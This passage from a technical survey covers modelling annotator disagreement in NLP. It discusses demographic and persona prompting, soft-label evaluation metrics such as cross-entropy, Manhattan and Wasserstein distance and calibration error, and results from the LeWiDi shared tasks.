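That experiment left open whether demographics help when a model has no other information about a person. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this on five datasets covering offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. They trained Llama 3 8B, an open-weight language model, to predict individual labels from the text alone, from the text plus the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus the annotator's ID number. Demographics improved the predictions somewhat, and ID numbers improved them much more. Adding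 demographics to the ID numbers made no substantial difference.

The small gain from demographics almost disappeared when the researchers tested the model on annotators who were not in the training data. The gain had come mainly from annotators whose combination of characteristics was unique in the test data. A description such as "Hispanic, 40 to 44 years old, a woman, a college degree" identified a single person, so the model had learned how particular people label rather than how groups do. The same effect could explain part of the gain from groups in *Jury Learning*, which recorded even more characteristics and tested the model on annotators who were in the training data.

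*When the Majority is Wrong*, however, found that demographics predicted individual ratings better than annotators' identities did. Group differences also seem strongest when the content concerns the group, as when LGBTQ annotators rate homophobic comments, but most of these datasets cover more general material. HS-Brexit, which contains tweets about immigration, is closer to the kind of dataset where a group perspective should appear.

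Groups can differ on average even though one member's label is a poor predictor of another's. A project that recruits one annotator from each group has therefore collected individual opinions rather than group views. Researchers who claim that labels express a group's perspective should test whether those labels help a model predict the labels of group members who were not in its training data.

Some developers ask a language model to answer as a member of a group instead of recruiting annotators. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this with 23 open-weight models on three of the same five tasks. When given no description of an annotator, the models produced ratings closest to those of white and college-educated annotators. Adding a description helped 10 of the 11 base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions. Of the 12 instruction-tuned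 models, the kind people use as assistants, it helped five and made five worse.

The harm fell mostly on minority groups and was greatest for offensiveness. Asking an instruction-tuned model to answer as a Black annotator moved its ratings away from those of real Black annotators, equivalent to shifting 30% of its probability one step along the five-point scale. Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than average on a scale from 0 to 1, but describing the annotator as Black raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings hardly differed from the average, yet describing the annotator as a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Occhipinti and colleagues interpret this as stereotyping. Their comparison data are limited to about six labels per text across all groups, but the results give developers good reason not to replace real annotators with such prompts.

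### Asking a language model how people will divide

A person's earlier labels predict their later ones better than demographics do. Orlikowski and colleagues used these labels to train a model, but a developer can also put them in a prompt, as some teams in the 2025 LeWiDi competition did. The developer shows a language model several texts with one annotator's labels and asks how that person would label a new text. This needs no training and can start with a handful of labels from a new annotator. However, a few examples may not reveal much about someone's standards, and some may be mistakes. Predicting a split among a hundred people also takes a hundred prompts.

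Asking the model for the whole split of labels at once takes less compute. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this on five datasets: the Gab Hate Corpus, three sets of emotion labels, and HelpSteer2, which contains preferences between chatbot responses. They compared three settings. In two, models trained on human feedback answered either immediately or after reasoning step by step. The third used DeepSeek-R1 family models, which had learned to reason at length by training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

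Ni and colleagues either asked a model what percentage of annotators would choose a label, or asked it ten times for the most likely label and counted the answers. The stated percentage was closer to the real split in 92.5% of 120 matched comparisons. This is partly a result of how the repeated question was worded, since a model that correctly names the most likely label ten times will appear to predict unanimity. Counting answers was usually better at predicting the majority label.

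When the models stated their predictions as percentages, step-by-step reasoning helped those trained on human feedback. On items where people were deeply divided, it brought them closer to the human split in 70% of comparisons. The DeepSeek-R1 models did worse than the others on these items, winning only 18% of comparisons, and longer reasoning rarely helped them. Results were mixed on a random sample of items. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which two of the largest models differed. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's response focused on the annotation guidelines, as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the other model's response covered how people's backgrounds might differ.

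None of the three settings was good at predicting deep divisions. Ni and colleagues selected the divided items so that the minority's share was always between a third and a half. A model that answered "50%" every time would therefore be off by at most 17 percentage points. Without examples in the prompt, the models trained on human feedback were off by 19 to 24 points when they reasoned step by step, and the DeepSeek-R1 models by 22 to 26, averaged over model sizes. The comparison may mostly show which models answer near 50% more often. These models are nearly two years old, and newer ones may do better.

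Small models trained on thousands of human labels often predicted disagreement better than the best prompted model. On a random sample from the Gab Hate Corpus, the correlation between predicted and real disagreement was 0.55 for the best small model and 0.46 for the best prompted one. On the preference data, the highest correlations were only 0.02 for the small models and 0.23 for the prompted ones. Neither method is yet reliable enough for developers to find divided preference pairs without asking several people about each one.

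## Scoring predictions against a spread of human answers

Suppose three of five annotators call a tweet offensive. One model gives "offensive" a probability of 0.45, and another gives it 0.99. Accuracy is the share of items on which a model's most probable label matches the gold label. It counts the first model as wrong and the second as right, although the first is much closer to the annotators' 60%. It also gives the same score to a model that predicts every split exactly and one that always gives the majority label a probability of 1.

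F1 has the same weakness, because it uses the same right-or-wrong counts:

$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of posts that both the model and the majority mark as hateful, $FP$ the number that only the model marks, and $FN$ the number that only the majority marks. F1 is more informative than accuracy when hateful posts are rare, but it still gives a post that split the annotators three to two the same weight as a unanimous one. The organisers chose the gold labels for the tied tweets in HS-Brexit at random, so any system's expected accuracy on those tweets is 50%.

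### Cross-entropy and Manhattan distance

Cross-entropy, the penalty used in soft-label training, can also serve as a test score, and Leonardelli and colleagues made it the main one in the 2023 LeWiDi competition. The score for one item is $-\sum_k p_k \ln q_k$, where $p_k$ is again the share of annotators who chose label $k$ and $q_k$ is the model's prediction. Lower scores are better. A perfect prediction scores $-0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 = 0.673$ on an item that divided annotators 60/40. If annotators were unanimous, a poor prediction that gives their label only 70% scores $-\ln 0.7 = 0.357$, which is better than the perfect prediction's score on the divided item.

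The best possible cross-entropy on an item is the entropy of its votes, which is 0.673 for a 60/40 split and zero for a unanimous vote. This entropy is the same for every system, so it doesn't affect their ranking on a shared test set. But comparing cross-entropy between items or datasets is misleading, because even perfect predictions score worse when the votes are more divided. Subtracting the entropy leaves the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for any perfect prediction.

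Manhattan distance avoids the problem by adding up the differences between the predicted and actual shares:

$$\text{MD} = \sum_{k} |p_k - q_k|$$

It gives 0 to the perfect prediction and 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 to the poor one. The last two rows of the table show another difference between the measures.

| Votes | Prediction | Cross-entropy | KL divergence | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 60/40 | 0.673 | 0 | 0 |
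| 100/0 | 70/30 | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0.6 |
| 60/40 | 90/10 | 0.984 | 0.311 | 0.6 |
| 60/40 | 30/70 | 0.865 | 0.192 | 0.6 |

Predictions of 90/10 and 30/70 both miss the annotators' 60/40 split by 30 percentage points. Cross-entropy and KL divergence give 90/10 the worse score, even though it has the right majority label, because it assigns only 10% probability to a label that 40% of annotators chose.

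Rizzi and co-authors examined such properties in *Soft Metrics for Evaluation with Disagreements* (2024). According to Leonardelli and colleagues, Rizzi's team found that cross-entropy behaves counterintuitively in several ways and that Manhattan and Euclidean distances suit tasks with two labels better. On such tasks, the two distances always rank predictions for an item identically, because one is a fixed multiple of the other. Rizzi and co-authors also warned that none of the measures they studied gives fair comparisons with more than two labels. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of perspectivist modelling, adds that divergence-based measures share cross-entropy's faults to a lesser extent.

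A model that gives zero probability to a label that anyone chose has an infinite cross-entropy, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Scoring software therefore has to replace the zero with a tiny number, and the score depends on that number. In the 2023 competition, a baseline that gave every item its dataset's most common label scored between 2.7 and 8.9, which is worse than the 0.693 it would have scored by answering 50/50 every time.

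The harsh penalty is useful when false certainty is harmful, as on a platform that uses a model's confidence to choose posts for human review. One extreme error may matter more there than several small ones. Manhattan distance is easier to interpret as a general description of how well predictions match the votes.

Manhattan distance also appears under other names. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, propose soft accuracy, which adds up the overlap between predicted and actual shares:

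$$\text{Soft accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k}\min(p_{ik}, q_{ik})$$

Here $i$ runs over the $N$ items. The result equals 1 minus half the average Manhattan distance, so it ranks systems in the same order, but it is easier to explain. For example, a prediction of 70/30 on a unanimous item scores 0.7 because it accounts for 70% of the votes.

Like ordinary accuracy, soft accuracy flatters a model that ignores a rare label. If annotators cast 10% of all their votes for "hateful", a model that never predicts any hate scores 0.9. Kurniawan and colleagues therefore also define a soft macro F1, which gives each of the $K$ labels its own score and then averages those scores. The score for label $k$ is:

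$$F_k = \frac{2\,O_k}{A_k + M_k}$$

Here $O_k$ is the overlap for that label, summed over all items, while $A_k$ and $M_k$ are the totals of the annotators' shares and of the model's predicted shares. The model that never predicts hate scores 0.95 on "not hateful" and 0 on "hateful", for an average of 0.47. Kurniawan and colleagues compared six measures and found that a soft measure agreed best with people's preferences, but only modestly. Training models directly to maximise the new scores worked less well than training them on soft labels or on each annotator's label separately.

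### Ordered scales

Manhattan distance treats labels as unordered, which is a mistake when they are points on a scale. The 2025 LeWiDi data include a reply, "hi", to someone who has just said "hi". Four people rated its sarcasm 1, 3, 1 and 2 on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 6 (completely), so the soft label is [0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0, 0, 0]. A model that puts all its probability on "2" has a Manhattan distance of 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.25 = 1.5 from this label. One that puts it all on "4", "5" or "6" has a distance of 2.0, the maximum.

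Wasserstein distance takes the order of the ratings into account. It is the smallest total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where each share of the votes is multiplied by the number of points it moves. Turning the four ratings into a unanimous "2" means moving half the votes up one point and a quarter down one, so the distance is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. A unanimous "6" means moving half the votes up five points, a quarter up four and a quarter up three, so the distance is 2.5 + 1 + 0.75 = 4.25.

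| Certain prediction | Manhattan distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 4.25 |

Only Wasserstein distance shows how far off "6" is. The general formula compares cumulative shares:

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} |P_k - Q_k|$$

Here $P_k$ is the share of annotators who gave a rating of $k$ or lower, and $Q_k$ is the model's prediction of that share. The formula treats every step on the scale as equally large. Someone who thinks the step from "not at all sarcastic" to "slightly sarcastic" is bigger than the others would need different weights. Leonardelli and colleagues say that the best way to evaluate ordinal judgements needs further thought.

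Wasserstein scores from different scales are not directly comparable. The largest possible distance is 5 on the six-point sarcasm scale. It is 10 in another LeWiDi dataset, where annotators rate whether two questions mean the same thing on a scale from −5 to 5. Random guesses averaged 1.543 on the sarcasm data and 3.350 on the paraphrase data. Dividing each score by the largest possible distance gives 0.31 and 0.34, so the guesses were about equally bad. This correction is incomplete because the worst possible score also depends on the votes. For example, if everyone rates a reply's sarcasm as 3, the worst possible score is 3, not 5.

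### Predicting each annotator

A system can predict the division of votes perfectly and still be wrong about who voted for what. The six annotators of the HS-Brexit tweet about refugees gave it 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0. A system that predicts 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 has the right soft label and a Manhattan distance of zero, but it is wrong about four of the six people. For unordered labels, the 2025 LeWiDi competition measured this with the error rate. For yes-or-no labels and $a$ annotators, it is:

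$$\text{ER} = \frac{1}{a}\sum_{j=1}^{a}|t_j - \hat{t}_j|$$

Here $t_j$ is annotator $j$'s label and $\hat{t}_j$ is the prediction. The system above has an error rate of 0.67. A system that predicts 0 for every annotator has a lower error rate, 0.33, even though it predicts no disagreement. Neither type of score can replace the other.

On an ordered scale, the normalised absolute distance divides each error by the length of the scale, $s$:

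$$\text{NAD} = \frac{1}{a}\sum_{j=1}^{a}\frac{|t_j - \hat{t}_j|}{s}$$

Predicting "2" for all four sarcasm raters gives errors of 1, 1, 1 and 0 points. The average error is 0.75 points, and dividing by 5 gives 15%. Predicting "6" for everyone gives an error of 85%.

Where annotators in the 2025 competition could choose several labels for one item, the organisers treated each label as a separate yes-or-no question and averaged the scores. For one inference item, two annotators chose entailment and two chose neutral. A system that predicts entailment for all four has a Manhattan distance of 1 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, which nobody chose. The average is 0.67. A dataset with many rarely used labels will therefore tend to produce low average distances, which look like good scores.

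Averaging error over annotators can hide a serious failure on some of them. If one annotator in ten always disagrees with the rest, a system that gives everyone the majority's answer has an error rate of only 10% but is wrong about that annotator every time. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, looked for this pattern in 46 datasets, using 15 algorithms that predict individual ratings. They calculated the squared error for each annotator separately and compared annotators within the same dataset and algorithm. The more often an annotator disagreed with others about the same texts, the worse the predictions for that annotator were.

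Some of that pattern is unavoidable, because people who rate carelessly disagree with others more often and no algorithm can predict random clicks. But the study shows that methods designed to preserve individual perspectives work best for the people whose perspectives a majority vote would have captured anyway. Annotators who had labeled fewer items did not get significantly worse predictions, which is surprising because Davani and colleagues' model did poorly for such annotators. A perspectivist evaluation should therefore report errors for each annotator or group, not only their average.

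### When the reference is only five votes

All the soft scores compare a model's predictions with the labels of the people who happened to rate each item, usually a small group. In the 2025 LeWiDi data, the sarcasm items have four to six raters and the irony items about five on average. Even a perfect prediction of how the wider population would vote will therefore rarely get the best score, zero.

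With Manhattan distance and a small panel, a false prediction can score better than a true one. Suppose 90% of people would call a tweet harmless and 10% would not. A panel of five will be unanimous 59% of the time. A model that correctly predicts 90/10 has an average distance of 0.24 from the panel's votes, while one that predicts that everyone would call the tweet harmless averages 0.20. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) uses half the Manhattan distance and calls it a proper scoring rule, meaning that an honest prediction gets the best expected score. This holds when the reference is the population's true split, but not when it is a handful of votes.

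Cross-entropy does not have this problem, because its expected value is lowest for the true split however many people vote. The same is true of the soft Brier score, which adds up squared differences:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

In the example, the honest model has an average Brier score of 0.036, and the model that predicts unanimity has an average of 0.056. The Brier score also stays finite when a model gives all its probability to a wrong answer, so it is a good second measure for datasets with few votes per item.

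Another option is to adjust the reference. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok with three to six annotators per item, adds one imaginary vote for the label and one against it before calculating the share. If $k$ of $N$ annotators chose a label, its share becomes $(k+1)/(N+2)$. Three unanimous votes then count as 80% and six as 87.5%, which reflects the greater uncertainty of an estimate from fewer annotators. But the adjustment makes plainly hateful posts look partly contested and penalizes a model that correctly predicts full agreement.

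Baan and colleagues suggest a way to judge whether an imperfect score is good. They used ChaosNLI, which has a hundred votes per item, and drew 20 of each item's votes at random to act as the prediction of an ideal but realistic classifier. They compared this classifier's errors with those of RoBERTa, a small language model they had trained on ordinary inference data. The two sets of errors looked very different, while a second sample of 20 votes per item produced almost the same errors as the first. The human samples had a slight advantage because their votes were also part of the reference, but this can't explain so large a gap. Most datasets have too few votes per item for this check.

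### Calibration when people disagree

Developers often want to know whether they can trust a model's confidence. A model is well calibrated in the usual sense if its predictions with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The standard measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts predictions into groups $B_m$ of similar confidence and compares each group's accuracy with its average confidence:

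$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\left|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

Calibration error compares a model's confidence with its accuracy, which here means agreement with the majority label. Baan and colleagues show that this makes the measure unusable on items where annotators disagree. They consider an oracle that predicts the exact share of votes for every item. Its top label always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is lower wherever people disagree. On the part of ChaosNLI drawn from SNLI, the oracle had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than RoBERTa's 0.14. The oracle could reduce its error only by predicting more agreement than there was.

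They propose three measures that compare the model with the votes on each item:

- The distribution error is half the Manhattan distance.
- The entropy error is the entropy of the prediction minus the entropy of the votes, and shows whether the model is too certain or too uncertain.
- The ranking score is the share of items on which the model puts the labels in the same order of popularity as the annotators did.

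Entropy error should be used alongside another measure. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) points out that entropy stays the same when the probabilities are swapped, so a prediction of 40/60 for an item that annotators split 60/40 has an entropy error of zero.

Baan and colleagues used these measures to test temperature scaling, a common correction that adjusts the confidence of all a model's predictions by the same rule. It cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distribution error fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The scaled model made fewer very bad predictions, but also fewer that closely matched the votes.

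In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained the same small model in several ways on ChaosNLI and showed how much the choice of measure can affect a comparison of training methods. Entropy correlation in the table is the correlation, across items, between the entropy of the model's predictions and the entropy of the human votes. It is higher when the model's predictions are more uncertain on the items that divide people more.

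| Training method | ECE (lower is better) | KL divergence (lower is better) | Entropy correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.036 | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Label smoothing | 0.099 | 0.177 | 0.460 |
| Soft labels | 0.098 | 0.136 | 0.643 |

The majority-label model has by far the best ECE, although its predictions are the furthest from the votes. As in the image experiment by Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, label smoothing, here at a strength of 30%, brings the predictions closer to the votes on average but does not help the model recognise contested items. The measures also differ in how many annotators they require. Soft labels from 10 annotators per item achieved 87% to 95% of the possible improvement in KL divergence, but entropy correlation kept improving until there were 20 to 50 annotators. These numbers come from one task with three labels, and Kohli does not expect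 them to apply exactly elsewhere.

*Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (Leznik, 2026) makes a smaller change to ECE for yes-or-no tasks. It keeps the groups but replaces each group's share of correct answers with its average soft label. A model that predicts every soft label exactly then scores zero, whereas in Leznik's simulation its ordinary ECE stayed at 0.115 however much data there was. But errors within a group can cancel out. If a model predicts 60% for two tweets whose soft labels are 90% and 30%, the average is right, so the measured error is zero. The item-by-item measures of Baan and colleagues would detect both errors.

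### Beyond matching the votes

Predictions that closely match the votes can still lead to bad decisions. If a platform removes posts that more than half of people find hateful, predictions of 49% and 51% lead to opposite actions, although the Manhattan distance between them is only 0.04. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that soft measures test whether a model reproduces the human distribution, not whether it makes good decisions.

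Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, propose using both kinds of score. They had 300 TikTok posts about a German state election, labelled by people on five questions, and grouped the questions by annotator agreement (Krippendorff's alpha). For the two questions with an alpha of at least 0.667, such as whether a post is political, they scored models against the majority label with F1. For the other three, such as whether a post is intolerant, they compared the average of five model runs with the average human label. The largest Qwen model was much better than the medium-sized one at recognising posts about the election (F1 of 0.84 against 0.40), but worse at predicting opinion on intolerance (squared error of 0.20 against 0.12).

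Ruiz and colleagues conclude that larger models are not always better at capturing disagreement. However, a model that always answered 50% would have a squared error of at most 0.25, and 13 of the 18 results on the three questions that divided annotators were 0.25 or worse. Most of these results were therefore no better than a constant answer would achieve. Grouping by question also puts unanimous posts among the contested ones, so grouping the posts themselves by disagreement would be more precise.

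*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* sets out seven requirements for models of subjective judgements. A model should recognise when a text allows several answers, what kind of disagreement is involved and why it arises. It should then predict the answers, match how common each one is, include minority views and present the result in a way that helps the user. Distance measures cover only the requirements about which answers people give and how often. They can't distinguish a text whose meaning is unclear from one that people understand but judge differently, because both might produce a 60/40 split. The meaning of "I hate boomers" is plain, but people disagree over whether boomers can be targets of hate speech. A threat to "take out" someone is unclear when the word used for that person can also mean a dog, and more context could settle the meaning.

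Most of the evaluation in the 64 papers the study reviewed concerned prediction. None of the papers explicitly tested whether a model could tell the two kinds of disagreement apart, and none examined how to present disagreement to users. The review was not exhaustive, and a single author classified each paper, but the imbalance is large enough that a few misclassified papers would not eliminate it.

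### Choosing a measure

The form of the labels narrows the choice considerably.

| Labels | Predicting the split | Predicting each annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Unordered, one per annotator | Manhattan distance | Error rate |
| Unordered, several allowed | Manhattan distance, averaged over labels | Error rate, averaged over labels |
| Ordered scale | Wasserstein distance, divided by the length of the scale | Normalised absolute distance |

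When each item has only a few votes, researchers should report the Brier score or cross-entropy alongside Manhattan distance, because a system can improve its Manhattan distance by exaggerating agreement. If they want to find contested items, they also need entropy correlation and a test set with many more votes per item than most datasets have.

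## What the Learning with Disagreements shared tasks found

Researchers who propose a way of learning from disagreement usually choose their own test data and scores. In the LeWiDi competitions, every team uses the same data and scores, which makes methods easier to compare. The organisers have run three editions and changed the design substantially each time.

| Edition | Material | Teams that submitted | Main scores |
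|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Parts of speech, repeated mentions, jokes, photographs | 1 | F1 and cross-entropy |
| 2023 | Hate speech, sexism, abuse of chatbots, offensive tweets | 30 | Cross-entropy |
| 2025 | Irony, sarcasm, paraphrase, inference | 15 | Distance from the soft label, error on each annotator |

### 2021: a hundred sign-ups and one entry

*SemEval-2021 Task 12* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) describes the first edition, which was part of a yearly series of competitions in language processing. The report covers five datasets, though the organisers' later reports count six. In the first, crowdworkers marked the part of speech of each word in a tweet. In the second, players of an online game decided whether a phrase referred to something already mentioned. The third asked which of two short texts, mostly puns, was funnier, and the last two were collections of photographs.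 The average number of labels per item ranged from 2.5 for photographs of outdoor scenes to 51 for CIFAR-10H, the small photographs of animals and vehicles that Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also used.

More than 100 groups signed up, but only one submitted predictions for the official test. The organisers later suspected that their baseline models were too hard to beat, or that few groups had expertise in both language and images. Two groups said they had failed to come up with a new method.

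Most of the evidence from 2021 therefore comes from the organisers' own comparison, in which they trained the same model on majority votes and on soft labels. The last column below gives the cross-entropy of a model that assigns every label the same probability.

| Task | F1, majority vote | F1, soft labels | Cross-entropy, majority vote | Cross-entropy, soft labels | Cross-entropy, equal probabilities |
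|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.753 | 0.767 | 2.263 | 1.084 | 2.485 |
| Repeated mentions | 0.906 | 0.928 | 0.397 | 0.273 | 0.693 |
| Outdoor scenes | 0.806 | 0.833 | 2.833 | 1.691 | 2.079 |
| CIFAR-10H | 0.646 | 0.698 | 2.610 | 1.052 | 2.303 |

Training on soft labels gave better results than training on majority votes on both scores every time. On the photographs, majority-vote training produced models so overconfident that assigning equal probability to every label would have given a better cross-entropy. Part of the cross-entropy gap may come from how the organisers made the targets. For the parts of speech and the outdoor scenes, they apparently used a formula that gives some probability even to labels nobody chose, which penalises a confident model even on items where all annotators agreed.

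None of these four tasks is subjective in the way hate speech is. The only subjective task was the one on jokes, and the organisers did not compare the two kinds of training on it. Their model for the jokes had a cross-entropy of 0.728, slightly worse than the 0.693 it would have scored by answering 50/50 every time. Of the data in all the editions, the joke pairs most closely resemble the preference pairs used to train AI assistants.

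The one team that took part, UOR, beat the organisers' models only on CIFAR-10H, where its stronger image network, trained on majority votes, reached an F1 of 0.769 and a cross-entropy of 0.827. On that dataset, using a better network improved even cross-entropy, the measure of how well a model predicts annotator disagreement, more than training on soft labels did.

### 2023: abuse and offence

For the second edition, the organisers dropped the images, chose only subjective tasks and supplied a deliberately weak baseline. More than 130 groups registered, 30 teams submitted predictions and 13 wrote papers.

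HS-Brexit and MD-Agreement were two of the four datasets. The third, ArMIS, contains 943 Arabic tweets that a conservative man, a moderate woman and a liberal woman labelled for sexism. In the fourth, ConvAbuse, experts in gender studies labelled about 4,000 conversations between people and chatbots for abuse. Annotators were unanimous on 65% of items in ArMIS and 86% in ConvAbuse. Teams predicted the soft label of each item.

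Cross-entropy depends on how divided the annotators were, so the winning scores need to be compared with those of 50/50 guessing and perfect prediction. Three teams tied for first on MD-Agreement with 0.472. Answering 50/50 every time scores 0.693, and a perfect prediction would score about 0.34 if the test tweets divided annotators as often as the whole dataset did. The best systems therefore closed about three fifths of the gap between 50/50 guessing and perfect prediction. On ArMIS, the best score was 0.469 and a perfect one would be about 0.22, so the winners closed slightly less than half of the gap.

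Leonardelli and colleagues also checked how often the hard labels of 14 of the best systems matched the majority. On the most divided items, where each label received between 40% and 60% of the votes, the systems were wrong 46% of the time. This is barely better than chance, but no system could do much better on such items. If 60% of the public find a tweet offensive, 40% of the five-person panels that split three to two over it will have a majority for "not offensive", and even a system that predicted public opinion perfectly would be wrong about those. Where votes were tied, the label was chosen at random, so it is unpredictable too. The 46% error rate is therefore better evidence against scoring divided items with hard labels than against the systems.

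The competition did not identify a best training method. The top two teams trained on soft labels, but so did some of the lowest-ranked teams. Two teams gave their models a separate output for each annotator, as Davani and colleagues had done, and their cross-entropies on HS-Brexit were 0.756 and 2.992. One of these teams, iLab, took one of the most strongly perspectivist approaches in the competition and came 20th overall. Implementation evidently mattered at least as much as the choice of method. Still, one team that ignored disagreement in training came 13th by F1 but only 18th by cross-entropy, as perspectivists would expect.

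Another team, Lon-eå, adapted its model's output to favour values that were possible given the number of annotators. With three annotators, the share who choose a label can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The adaptation mostly failed, although it did produce the best hard labels on ArMIS.

None of the seven best teams published a paper, and the organisers have only partial descriptions of three of the top systems. The organisers report that systems using information about the annotators or extra layers of annotation generally did better, but they could check this only for the 18 teams that described their work. The eighth-placed team, from the University at Buffalo, did publish a paper. It trained a separate model for each annotator on HS-Brexit and ArMIS, where every annotator had labelled every item, and needed other methods for the other two datasets.

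### 2025: predicting the split and the person

The third edition replaced cross-entropy with Manhattan and Wasserstein distance and added a second track. In the first track, teams predicted the soft label for each item, and in the second they predicted what each annotator had answered. Leonardelli and colleagues describe four datasets:

- MultiPICo has 18,778 replies from Twitter and Reddit in nine languages. A pool of 506 crowdworkers judged whether each reply was ironic, with about five judgements per reply.
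- The Conversational Sarcasm Corpus has about 7,000 replies to imagined situations, each with four to six ratings for sarcasm from 1 to 6.
- The paraphrase data consist of 500 pairs of questions. The same four people rated every pair from −5 to 5 and explained their ratings.
- The inference data are the four annotators' first-round labels and explanations from VariErr NLI.

Careful annotators can differ widely in their paraphrase ratings. Four of them rated whether "Have you seen an alien craft?" means the same as "Have you ever seen an alien?" and gave scores of −1, −3, 5 and 4.

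Fifteen teams submitted predictions, half as many as in 2023, and nine wrote papers. The table shows the three highest-ranked systems and a baseline that gave the most frequent answer. Lower scores are better, and scores are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset and track | Baseline | Opt-ICL | DeMeVa | twinhter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony, soft label | 0.518 | 0.422 | 0.469 | 0.447 |
| Irony, individuals | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.300 | 0.319 |
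| Sarcasm, soft label | 1.170 | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.835 |
| Sarcasm, individuals | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.172 | 0.228 |
| Paraphrase, soft label | 3.231 | 1.200 | 1.120 | 0.983 |
| Paraphrase, individuals | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.134 | 0.080 |
| Inference, soft label | 0.595 | 0.449 | 0.382 | 0.233 |
| Inference, individuals | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.228 | 0.124 |

Opt-ICL, which Sorensen and Choi (2025) describe in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, was the overall winner in both tracks. They built it on Gemma 3, an open-weight language model with 12 billion parameters, which they trained first on more than 40 other datasets with varied human answers and then on the competition data. To predict one person's answer, they gave the model that person's demographics and as many of their past labels as fitted into the prompt, usually between 16 and 35. They then took the model's probability for each possible answer. For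 the soft label, they averaged these probabilities over the people who had labelled the item, and for two of the datasets they also mixed in the single answer predicted for each person.

On the irony data, Opt-ICL improved on the baseline much more at predicting how annotators split than at predicting each annotator's label. Its distance from the soft labels was 19% lower than the baseline's, but its error on individual labels was only 9% lower. Out of every 1,000 individual labels, the baseline got 684 right and Opt-ICL got 711. No other team beat the baseline at predicting individual irony labels by a statistically significant margin. Across all four datasets, only four teams ranked above the baseline at predicting individual labels, although some of the others had skipped a dataset and received random scores for it.

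There may be little room for improvement on individual irony labels. When Abercrombie and colleagues asked people to label the same contested items twice, the second answer differed from the first about a quarter of the time. If irony labels are similarly unstable, an error rate of 29% could be close to the best possible. The competition's data contain no repeated labels, so they cannot be used to check this. The small panels also limit the soft-label scores. If the public split 60/40 on every reply, even a perfect forecast of that split would score 0.33 on average against the votes of five people, so 0.422 is closer to the best achievable score than it appears.

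Individual predictions were much better for sarcasm, where Opt-ICL missed a person's rating by an average of 0.8 points, compared with 1.2 for the baseline. Some of that gain may come from learning how people use a rating scale. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) noticed such a habit in the paraphrase data. One annotator gave 0 to most pairs whose sentences didn't contradict each other, even unrelated ones that the other annotators would have rated negatively. Their models copied the habit for that annotator and never predicted 0 for two others who rarely used it. This difference between annotators is real and predictable, but it isn't a disagreement about what the questions mean.

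### Do soft labels need individual predictions?

Leonardelli and colleagues report that all three top systems built their soft labels from predictions for individual annotators, and infer that understanding annotators' behaviour improves predictions in general. DeMeVa, the simplest example, prompted GPT-4o with ten of each annotator's past labels and counted the predicted answers to form its soft labels.

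Two results weaken the inference. First, a team called PromotionGo entered only the soft-label track for irony and used no information about annotators. It trained a small multilingual model directly on the distance the organisers used for scoring, enlarged the training data by translating texts into other languages and back, and averaged several models. Its score of 0.428 was not significantly different from Opt-ICL's 0.422, so the two tied for first place. Second, *twinhter at LeWiDi-2025* (Nguyen and Dang, 2025) reports 0.86 on sarcasm for the model with annotator information and 0.835 for the version without it. The official leaderboard lists 0.835, so the third-placed system apparently did not use individual predictions for sarcasm.

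Counting individual predictions also tends to miss some disagreements. Ignatev and colleagues found that their models often predicted unanimity on items that look straightforward but divided the annotators. In one, a post recalls old Indian coins and how much half an anna used to buy, and the reply is "How old are you?" The language models treated the question as sincere, while more than half of the annotators found it ironic. If a model misses one reading of an item, it will miss it for every annotator whose past labels don't suggest that reading.

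One team, which entered only the inference soft-label track, tried to find second readings directly. It had a language model write 128 explanations per item, grouped those that implied one another, and used the spread of the groups to measure ambiguity. Its distance of 0.308 counted as a tie for first with twinhter's 0.233 because the test set had only 50 items.

### Past labels and demographics

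Sorensen and Choi removed parts of Opt-ICL one at a time to see which mattered. These are the errors on individual annotators:

| Version | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| Only one past label in the prompt | 0.305 | 0.185 | 0.216 | 0.321 |
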